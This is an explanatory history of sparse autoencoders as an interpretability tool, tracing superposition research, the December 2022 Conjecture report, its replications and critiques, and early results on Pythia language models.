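# How sparse autoencoders passed from small research groups to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

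## What sparse autoencoders do and the problem they were meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the startup Conjecture, posted an interim report that proposed using SAEs for this. Independent researchers replicated and extended the work in 2023. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on large models.

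That sequence suggests that a few people with little computing power decided what the largest laboratories would study next. Whether they did depends partly on how much of the idea was new in December 2022 and how much followed from a problem Anthropic had already described.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. In some layers, the model applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. A simple example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each position in the resulting list is called a *neuron*.

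A neural network would be easiest to understand if each neuron represented one concept. Some neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper where most of this history begins, reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A later Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst who sees it fire learns very little about the text.

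Labelling the neurons one by one therefore fails, and the natural alternative is to look for meaning in *directions*. A famous early example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". This suggests that something like gender has its own direction, spread over many positions in the list. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ A clean neuron is the special case where a feature's direction runs along one axis.

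The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it treats "cat plus car" as no different from "cat". "Any property a human understands" is too narrow, since a protein-folding network might detect chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They tentatively settle on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The SAE literature needs the notion of a *true feature*, a property that the model is supposed to represent as a direction, but nobody has a list of the true features of any real language model to check results against.

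The assumption that features are single directions also needs some qualification. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, but suggests that sparse methods can still find local structure there.

### Superposition

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, polysemantic neurons exist because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. If that is right, polysemanticity is unavoidable, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

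A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored along these almost perpendicular directions interfere with one another. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too. This matters less for rare features, since two of them seldom occur together, and language has many rare features. Most tokens, for example, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models can recall facts about several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one token in a million.

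To see whether networks really do this, the Anthropic team built one whose true features they had chosen themselves. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance $I_i$. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions $m$ and then tries to restore it:

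$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Training minimises the importance-weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$. The experimenters can see the direction that represents feature $i$ by looking at column $W_i$ of the matrix.

When a network has two dimensions to represent five features, the number it keeps depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never keeps more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the data.

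The reason is visible in the loss. For a network without the ReLU, the error behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, and it rises whenever two directions overlap, whether they point partly towards each other or partly away. Without a ReLU, the two effects balance so that representing an extra feature never reduces the total. Adding the ReLU changes the right-hand sum. When only one feature is active and its direction points partly away from another's, the other feature's output is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Negative overlap therefore adds no error as long as features occur one at a time, which is why the network tends to arrange features in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

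The switch is abrupt. In a still smaller experiment, with two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from ignoring one feature to storing both in opposite directions as sparsity and relative importance change. The team also showed that a network can compute on features stored this way. Taking the absolute value of one feature normally requires two neurons, so 40 neurons should serve 20 features. But when trained on 100 sufficiently sparse features, a 40-neuron network approximated the absolute values of more than 40 of them. In the sparsest runs, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

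The number of features that can be packed into a given number of dimensions is limited. Elhage and colleagues borrow a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It implies (loosely, since the settings differ) that the number of dimensions $m$ must grow at least in proportion to $-n(1-S)\log(1-S)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $S$ is the probability that a feature is inactive. At a fixed sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, not exponentially. The limit rises quickly as features get rarer, and is about 33 times higher for features active one time in a thousand than for features active one time in ten.

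This result is solid for toy networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced core plots from an early draft with their own code. In 2022, extending the claim to real language models was an extrapolation. The toy networks did reproduce some patterns seen in real ones, such as clean and polysemantic neurons side by side in the same layer. But the team thought the tidy polygons might occur only in toy networks, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hypothesis has since become the working assumption of much of the field. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for it as ample but add that a principled account of why it arises was still missing.

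### Three ways out

The Anthropic team cared about superposition because of safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature connected with deception takes part in a particular computation, which they can't establish by looking at examples of bad behaviour. Superposition leaves them with no obvious list to check. The paper proposed three remedies.

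One approach was to build models without superposition. In the toy networks this is easy to do by penalizing hidden activations during training and accepting a higher error. The team expected this to work in real models too, though with considerably worse performance. But Bricken and colleagues report that they trained models in which superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron is used to help predict the next token, and four equally likely features A, B, C and D each call for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its probability among three tokens, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability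 between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Since language models are trained to reduce cross-entropy loss, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach would not work for them.

Another remedy was to leave the model alone and search its activations afterwards for the directions of its features. This is *sparse dictionary learning*: finding a set of directions such that each data point is a weighted sum of only a few of them. Neuroscientists and computer scientists had worked on the problem for decades. Searching afterwards can't damage the model, but Elhage and colleagues listed four drawbacks:

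- Nobody knows how many features to look for.
- The features found are not parts of the network's visible structure, so a further step is necessary to connect them with its neurons and weights.
- Training exerts no pressure in the analyst's favour. Whatever superposition the model has is baked in.
- The scale is daunting. For a large model they pictured a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, to factor into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

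The remaining option was a hybrid approach of training a model with somewhat less superposition, then searching it for features. The argument was that a fully trained model is at a minimum of its training loss, where a small change in the amount of superposition barely affects the loss. It should therefore be possible to reduce superposition slightly with almost no harm to performance.

SAEs search for a model's features after it has been trained. "Toy Models of Superposition", which Anthropic published in September 2022, described this general remedy but did not show that any particular method could carry it out.

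### The autoencoder in formulas

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. From here on $x$ stands for an activation taken from the language model under study. The SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a list of strengths $f_i$, none of them negative. The decoder adds up directions $d_i$ in those proportions to rebuild the activation. Each pair of a strength and a direction is a *learned feature*. There are normally more of them than the activation has dimensions, and the ratio between the two is the *expansion factor*. (Practical versions add a constant to the reconstruction.)

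The second part of the loss is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the sum of the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The directions must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. No term in the loss measures meaning, so if the learned features turn out to be things a person can name, that is a discovery about the model and the data.

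A small example shows what the encoder can and can't do. Three features lie in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart, which is how Elhage and colleagues expect a network to store three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. The dot product of any two directions is $-\tfrac12$. The encoder weights are the directions themselves, and $b = 0$.

If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the two-dimensional activation yields $(2, 0, 0)$, the correct strengths of all three features.

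If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the dot products are $1$, $1$ and $-2$, and the ReLU gives $(1, 1, 0)$. The SAE identifies the correct features, but at half their true strength, because each partly cancels the other. If all three are active at strength 2, the directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as if none were active, so recovery depends on few features being active at once.

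The example also shows why the L1 penalty is needed. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to every strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so $(2,0,0)$, $(3,1,1)$ and $(5,3,3)$ all rebuild the same activation perfectly. Their squared error is zero, but their penalties are $2\lambda$, $5\lambda$ and $11\lambda$, so the true answer, $(2,0,0)$, has the lowest loss of the three. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths slightly. With one feature active at strength 2, the loss is lowest when the SAE outputs $2 - \lambda/2$.

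No choice of weights lets a single layer of ReLUs get every lone feature and every pair right in this plane. A slower method could, because $(2,2,0)$ is the only way to build the two-feature activation from at most two of the directions. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods but chose the weaker SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model itself cannot read, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the SAE's encoder. That seems a fair reason to choose a simple encoder, but it doesn't show that the features found are the true ones.

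### Who was involved

The small groups in this history were alike in their size and in lacking a frontier model of their own. They included both nonprofits and companies, so the common division between independent or nonprofit researchers and companies doesn't fit. Conjecture, which produced the first report, was a for-profit startup founded in March 2022. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. MATS is a nonprofit training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Apollo Research started in London in 2023 under a nonprofit sponsor. Goodfire, founded in 2024, is a venture-funded, for-profit interpretability company. Of the three large laboratories, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI was a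 for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit throughout the period that matters most here, and became a public benefit corporation in 2025. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet.

A small group doesn't set an agenda just by posting an idea first, since a laboratory might have reached the same method unaided a few months later. In this case, Anthropic had a head start on the problem. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote, in a comment published with a later edition of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, that its results and "strategic picture" inspired their work on the second of its remedies. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had also replicated the paper's toy-model results, so people at all three laboratories knew about superposition before Conjecture posted its work.

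On the least generous reading of the small groups' role, Anthropic set the agenda and a startup did some of the work. A stronger claim for the small groups would need evidence that the laboratories put people and computing power into SAEs sooner, or in place of something else, because outsiders had shown that the method worked. Small groups could also have influenced later work, through code and measurements that the laboratories adopted or through tests that changed the laboratories' views of the method. The remaining questions are whether any of this happened and whether the laboratories would have ended up in the same place without it.

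## Experiments on artificial data: the December 2022 report and its replications

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at Conjecture, began with artificial data because a real language model's true features aren't known, so there was nothing to check results against. For their December 2022 report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they chose a set of true features, mixed them into artificial activations, and checked whether an SAE given only the mixtures could recover the features. Elhage and colleagues had already used artificial features to show that networks create superposition, and the Conjecture team used them to test whether a simple method could undo it.

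It was not certain that an SAE would find the true features, because it is trained to rebuild activations from a few parts, and a wrong set of parts might do that equally well. Earlier results gave some reason to expect success. Mathematicians had proved that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations of known directions, and Whittington and colleagues had shown in 2022 that autoencoders recover true features under certain constraints, including sparsity. Even so, the result slightly surprised the team, and a couple of other researchers working on the problem hadn't thought it obvious either.

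### Making data with known answers

The artificial activations had 256 dimensions and 512 true features. Each feature was a random direction. To make one activation, the team picked an average of five features at random, scaled each by a random strength between 0 and 1, and added them up.

In language, some features are more common than others and some tend to appear together, so the team gave the 512 features different chances of being picked. They drew 512 correlated random numbers and converted each into a value between 0 and 1. They then made these values decay exponentially down the list, so that early features were more common than late ones, and rescaled them to keep the average at five active features. A reader pointed out, and the team conceded, that this produces a weaker correlation than it suggests, because only the features' probabilities are correlated. Once those probabilities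 are set, each feature is picked independently of the others.

The superposition here is mild. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/16, positive or negative. When an SAE measures a feature's strength along its true direction, four other active features typically add an error of about 0.07, compared with an average strength of 0.5.

The SAE had the form given earlier, but the team averaged both parts of the loss. For activations with $n$ dimensions and an SAE with $K$ learned features, training minimised

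$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i f_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Dividing by $K$ looks harmless, but it caused some trouble later.

An SAE can learn the right features in any order, so the team needed a score that ignores order. They used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each of the $G$ true features $t_g$, MMCS takes the similarity to the closest learned direction $d_j$, and then averages:

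$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j \cos(d_j, t_g)$$

If three true features have closest matches of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the MMCS is 0.7. Three mediocre matches of 0.7 would give the same score, so the average doesn't show how many features were matched closely. Learned features that match no true feature don't lower the score. The realistic minimum is above zero, because 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.2. Some of them would lie fairly close to any given true feature by chance.

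### What the SAE recovered

With 512 learned features, one for each true feature, the SAE recovered the true directions when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A weaker penalty left too many learned features active at once, and a stronger one left too few. The tenfold range is helpful because researchers studying a real model don't know its true features, so they can't use them to tune $\alpha$.

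The number of learned features mattered even less, provided it was large enough. At $\alpha = 0.1$, SAEs with one to eight times as many learned features as true ones recovered the true features almost completely, and MMCS fell only slowly beyond that. This was encouraging because the number of features in a real model is unknown, and it meant that guessing too high would mostly waste computing power.

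Larger SAEs seemed to need larger values of $\alpha$, and a chart of recovery against SAE size and penalty showed a clean diagonal boundary. Charlie Steiner, a reader, couldn't see why adding useless learned features should change the right penalty, and asked whether the team was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere. They were dividing the L1 term by $K$, so doubling $K$ halved the penalty on each unit of strength, and $\alpha$ had to double to compensate. The reply to Steiner defended the averaging as practical. In a later comment under Conjecture's post, Sharkey called it "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find than necessary. Researchers who repeated the work in June 2023 removed the division, and a single penalty then worked over a broad range of sizes.

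### Choosing settings without the answers

MMCS against the true features can be calculated only when those features are known, as they are in artificial data. In most of the report's remaining work on artificial data, the team therefore looked for signs of success that they could also observe in a real model. They proposed three, hoping that if one misled them, the others would not.

One sign was the presence of dead units, which are learned features that never become active. The team counted a unit as dead if it had stayed at zero for the last 500 training batches, or 128,000 activations. Dead units almost never appeared when the SAE had no more learned features than there were true ones. They began to appear when the SAE was too large or the penalty too strong. The largest SAE without dead units had exactly 512 learned features, and the strongest penalty at which it had none was $\alpha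 = 0.177$. This combination was well inside the range where recovery was best.

The loss gave another sign of whether an SAE had found the right directions. As the team raised $\alpha$, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat for a while and then jumped, and the L1 part of the loss also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero. MMCS was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. A low reconstruction error was not enough, because an SAE with too weak a penalty can rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions.

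The remaining method was to compare SAEs with one another. The team reasoned that a set of learned features can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two SAEs with enough learned features should both find the true ones, so the smaller SAE's features should have close matches in the larger. An SAE that is too small might learn blends of features that occur together, which a larger SAE would not reproduce. If both are too large, their leftover units will differ. MMCS between a smaller SAE and larger ones should therefore peak when the smaller one has the right size and penalty.

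The team reported that this worked on the artificial data, though their chart is less clear. Agreement was very high over a wide range of sizes and appears to peak for SAEs with only half as many learned features as there were true ones. A plausible explanation is that a small SAE learns the most common true features correctly instead of blending them. A larger SAE would then agree with it on everything the small one has learned, so high agreement would mean that the learned features are real, but not that the list is complete.

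### Failure on a language model

The team then tried the method on a language model they had trained on Wikipedia text. The model had six layers and 31 million parameters, and it passed a list of 256 numbers from one layer to the next. Each layer contained 1,024 neurons, and the SAEs learned to reconstruct these neurons' activations. If the artificial data resembled the model's activations, the three signs should have looked similar in both.

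On real data, these measures did not give a clear count of the model's features. Even the largest SAE, with 102,400 learned features, had no dead units, which on the artificial data would have meant that the model had at least that many true features. The loss fell sharply at around 1,024 learned features and had a flat region near 32,000, but no clear peak. A commenter from Anthropic reported that their own work had also shown clear bends in the loss on synthetic data, but none so far on real data. The agreement between SAEs of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, so they were often learning quite different features.

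The report nevertheless described "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model of width 256 held more than 100,000 features in superposition, or about 400 per dimension. This evidence rested entirely on the absence of dead units, which could also have a more mundane explanation. Units take time to die, so an SAE that has not finished training may have no dead units, however many features the model has. The team saw a hint of this in the model's first layer, where some units died in SAEs with about 10,000 learned features. They wondered whether the larger SAEs would also have lost units with longer training.

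The number suggested that SAEs might be too expensive to use on large models. For one layer of this small model, the team had stored about 15 million activations, roughly 8 gigabytes, and trained SAEs many times larger than the layer. If a large model needed hundreds of learned features for every dimension, extracting them might cost more than training the model had. The team had been the first to propose SAEs for this purpose, but they worried that the method might be no use where it was most needed, on frontier models, and especially for checking those models repeatedly during training. They wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because many readers had taken it more seriously than its caveats justified.

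Conjecture listed several other possible reasons for the failure:

- A real feature might be a spread of nearby directions instead of a single one.
- Real activations might contain noise that no set of features explains.
- The artificial features could point in negative directions, while the neurons' activations were mostly positive.
- Two features per dimension might be far too few.
- The artificial data might have the wrong mix of common and rare features, or the wrong correlations.

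Several readers commented on the ratio of two features per dimension. Steiner thought it was too small, and Tom Lieberum, later a co-author of Google DeepMind's work on SAEs, called it very favourable. Sharkey agreed that interference was probably much stronger in real networks, and that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch. Lieberum also asked the team to justify their assumptions by looking at the activations they were trying to imitate. Ryan Greenblatt asked why all the artificial features should have strengths on the same scale, and Sharkey answered that there was no principled reason. Greenblatt would have preferred to let a small network create its own superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and then try to recover the features from that. The reply was that random directions in 256 dimensions are already spread out in much the same way, so training another network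 didn't seem worthwhile.

### A smaller model, and code that anyone could run

In January and February 2023 the same three researchers tried again, and at the end of April they posted the results as a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. They used a much smaller language model, with a width of 16 and with 64 neurons in each layer. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight true features per dimension instead of two, and changed the curve that made some features rarer than others.

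This time the charts for the language model looked much more like those for the artificial data. The team very tentatively put the number of features in the third layer at between 512 and 1,024. From a hand-labelled sample, they estimated that about 600 were easy to name, or roughly nine per neuron. They suspected that the December SAEs had looked so different because they were severely undertrained. That may well be right, but the language model and the artificial data had also changed, so the better match doesn't show which change was responsible.

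The slides describe a random sample of 31 learned features, some of them very specific. One is active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on Greek letters, and another on the 9 in years that begin with 19. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, including one that responded both to abbreviations for "equations" and to fragments of words for parts of the brain. They had not yet compared the learned features with ordinary neurons or with random directions. Without such a comparison, a list of interpretable features is hard to judge, because some neurons are interpretable too.

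The code for these experiments was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith wrote their own. On 2 June 2023, in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they reproduced the charts of feature recovery, dead units and agreement between SAEs on artificial data, and released the code so that others could test and extend it. They also mention replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

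Two weeks later Cunningham and Riggs Smith reported on a real but tiny language model, with a width of 32 and 128 neurons per layer. They had trained it in about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. It was a poor model even for its size. On average, its predictions of the next token were about as uncertain as an even choice among 170 tokens. But they reproduced the core results of the April update on it and made an important improvement to the measurements.

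They plotted the similarity for each learned feature separately, rather than reporting only the average between two SAEs, and found two distinct groups. Some features had an almost identical partner in the larger SAE. The rest were no more similar to their closest match than random directions would be, with similarities of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. Most features had a close partner in an SAE with 512 learned features, but most had none in an SAE with 2,048, and many of those were never active. The larger SAE still had more features with a close partner, even though its average similarity was lower. These close matches are much better evidence of something consistent in the model than a middling MMCS, although two SAEs trained in the same way on the same activations could also match because they share a bias.

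The replication gave less support to the idea that undertraining explained everything. Agreement rose with further training, but slowly, and Cunningham and Riggs Smith could not tell whether it would ever be complete. They also found that the SAEs were not just rediscovering individual neurons, since the learned features each depended on more than a few. A typical feature that recurred across SAEs drew on about 85 of the 128 neurons, compared with 82 for a random direction, by an index that weights neurons by the strength of their connection.

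Many of the features looked interpretable, but the two replicators would not claim anything significant until they had systematically compared the features with neurons and with the directions that older methods find. They proposed having a language model write and score explanations for hundreds of units, and asked readers to fund this work, which they estimated would cost a few thousand dollars.

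### Shrinkage

In the comment where he listed his regrets, Sharkey guessed that the report had saved between 0.1 and 4 months of work on superposition. He also pointed out that the L1 penalty makes sparse autoencoders underestimate how strongly features are active, a problem that the artificial-data experiments had not revealed.

A reader replied with an example that makes this obvious. Suppose an SAE has a single learned feature and must reconstruct the number 2. Its guess is $x$, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess:

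$$(2-x)^2 + x$$

The correct answer, $x=2$, has no error but a penalty of 2, for a total of 2. At $x=1.5$ the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, for a total of 1.75. This is the minimum, since the derivative $-2(2-x)+1$ is zero at $x=1.5$. The SAE has learned the right feature but underestimates its strength by a quarter, and more training will not help because 1.5 minimizes the loss it is trained on.

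The error is the same size whatever a feature's true strength, so it distorts weak features most. With the same penalty, a feature of strength 10 would come out as 9.5, while a feature of strength 0.5 would come out as zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this error *shrinkage* in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and propose one of several later remedies.

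The December experiments could easily have missed this underestimation of feature strengths because MMCS compares only directions. An SAE that halved every strength could still get the maximum score of 1. The effect was also small at the settings the team used. Under their loss, the strength of a feature active by itself comes out too low by $\alpha n/2K$, which is 0.025 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 512 learned features, or 5 percent of the average strength.

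Shrinkage can be larger on a real model. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) compared the length of each activation with that of its reconstruction in Pythia 70m, a small open language model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 percent as long as the originals. This is only a rough measure of shrinkage, since a reconstruction is also too short when the SAE misses some features completely.

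### Harder tests with known answers

Recovering planted features shows that an SAE trained this way can find sparse directions in data made of them, but not that a language model's activations are made of them. One reader of the December report suggested a control in which an SAE is trained on data that clearly have few features, such as points from a dozen clusters or points scattered at random over a square, to see whether it finds many anyway. Sharkey replied that he would be curious to see the results.

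The December test was also an easy one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that about two features per dimension makes recovery too simple. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The compressed-sensing limit that Elhage and colleagues borrowed estimates how many dimensions recovery needs. It gives about 23 for the December data, which had 256 dimensions, and about 101 for the 2026 data, which had 100. The limit leaves out a constant, so neither figure means much by itself, but relative to the dimensions available, the 2026 requirement is about eleven times larger.

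Korznikov and colleagues tested four recent kinds of SAE, none of which relies on the plain L1 penalty of the December report. When all the true features were equally common, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest learned features for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent of the true features. The other three recovered almost none, although they reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched just 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others between 7 and 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, yet the SAEs still reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. These results fit the December report's warning that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

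These results are consistent with the December ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds, in theory and on artificial data, that SAEs generally recover all the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. In the December data, each feature was active about 1 percent of the time on average, and there was enough room for the directions to overlap very little. The experiment established that a very simple method could work under favourable conditions, which justified trying it on language models but gave little reason to expect it to find everything in them.

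Failure on artificial data is more informative than success. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that an SAE that can't recover features from data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many are arranged in hierarchies, where one feature can be active only when another is, as a feature for "golden retriever" would be active only when the one for "dog" is. None of the SAEs they tested performed perfectly. The benchmark also reproduced several patterns that researchers had seen in SAEs trained on language models, which is some reason to think that its results apply to those SAEs too.

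One of those patterns is relevant to the choice of a simple encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a more powerful SAE that selects its learned features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. It reconstructed activations better than simpler SAEs by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. Reconstruction error alone would therefore have made it look like an improvement.

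## First results on real language models, July to October 2023

By October 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith and three colleagues had tested learned features against neurons and older methods on two real language models, a comparison that was still missing in June. A team at Anthropic had similarly compared learned features with neurons on its own model. Both teams found the learned features more interpretable than the alternatives they tried. Neither had a known answer to check against, so their results depend on the quality of the substitutes they used.

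### Checking features without a known answer

The obvious substitute is to have a person read passages in which a learned feature is active and try to say what they have in common. This is slow, and readers are easily fooled, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if they see only the passages where it is most active. A careful rater samples passages from the whole range of activation strengths and does not know whether each unit is a neuron or a learned feature.

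An *autointerpretability score* replaces the person with a language model. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the procedure in 2023 for ordinary neurons, and Cunningham (2023), in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, applied it to learned features:

1. Run 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens through the model under study and record how active the feature is on every token.
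2. Pick the 20 fragments where it is most active, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the recorded activity, and ask for an explanation of when the feature is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation, without the recorded activity, and have it predict the feature's activity on each token of ten other fragments. Five are fragments where the feature is very active, and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the feature's actual activity.

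A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means the explanation was no help. The score depends on the explanation as well as the feature. One of Cunningham's features was active on dollar, pound and euro signs, but GPT-4 described it as a feature for the dollar sign in financial data. That explanation scored 0.38, and a broader one would probably have scored higher.

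The remaining substitute is to interfere with the model. In *ablation*, researchers subtract a learned feature's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation, let the model finish its computation, and see which predictions change. They can also hold the feature at a high value and see what the model writes. An SAE trains only on activations, without information about what the model does with them afterwards. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that if removing a feature has the effect its name suggests, the feature is more than a pattern in the text.

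### The July posts

In *Tentatively Found 600 Monosemantic Features in a Small LM*, Riggs Smith (2023) moved from the tiny home-made model to Pythia-70M, one of EleutherAI's open language models. He trained SAEs on the 2,048 neurons in one of its layers. On the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w", two learned features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the neurons' activity. One represented the letter w and had a strength of 4, and the other represented a letter that follows "Let" and had a strength of 7.

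The count of more than 600 features relied on agreement between two SAEs he had trained separately. He checked the 70 best-matched features by hand, spending about two minutes on each. Most of the badly matched ones were active fewer than ten times in the 500,000 tokens he searched, so he could not judge them. After training on more data, he found some badly matched features that seemed meaningful. Requiring agreement between SAEs therefore excludes some real features along with the bad ones. He expected the layer to contain between 8,000 and 16,000 features.

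Riggs Smith closely studied one feature that was active on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematics, but not on the one that closes it. The feature also responded very weakly to the dollar sign in "$100 billion tariff", so it might have been a general dollar-sign feature. He tested this by putting each token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". The tokens that most reduced the feature's activity were related to money. Ablating the feature seemed to change only the model's predictions for LaTeX-related tokens. By one reasonable threshold, the feature drew on about 60 neurons, so it was not just a relabelled neuron. He acknowledged that a single case study could be cherry-picked.

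Cunningham's post used the automated score to compare SAE features with neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which their distribution least resembles a bell curve. He scored between 40 and 150 directions from each set. For the neuron activations of one Pythia-70M layer, the SAE features scored higher than all four alternatives. The first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons.

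An SAE feature has an advantage over a bare direction. Its encoder almost always learns a negative constant, so the feature stays at zero until the evidence for it passes a threshold, which removes a lot of noise. Cunningham checked whether this explained the result. Giving neurons and random directions a similar threshold did not noticeably improve their main scores. Without their thresholds, SAE features still seemed to beat both, but they were almost useless for predicting activity in random fragments.

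He also tried the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, where the SAE features scored no better than single positions in the list. Cunningham thought this was misleading, because some positions stay high through an entire passage. Suppose, for example, that a position has strengths 7, 9, 8 and 6 on four tokens in a passage full of numbers, and 0, 2, 1 and 1 on four tokens of ordinary prose. Given the explanation "numbers", GPT-3.5 predicts 8 throughout the numerical passage and 0 throughout the prose. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.96, yet the explanation accounts for none of the variation within either passage.

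When Cunningham scored the most active fragments and the random fragments separately, the SAE features did better on both. His diagnosis is convincing, but he made it after seeing a disappointing result, so the claim about the residual stream needed another test.

### Two Pythia models

That test came in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a stream 512 numbers wide, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a stream 1,024 wide. They trained each SAE on 5 million to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. OpenAI donated the credits for the automated scoring.

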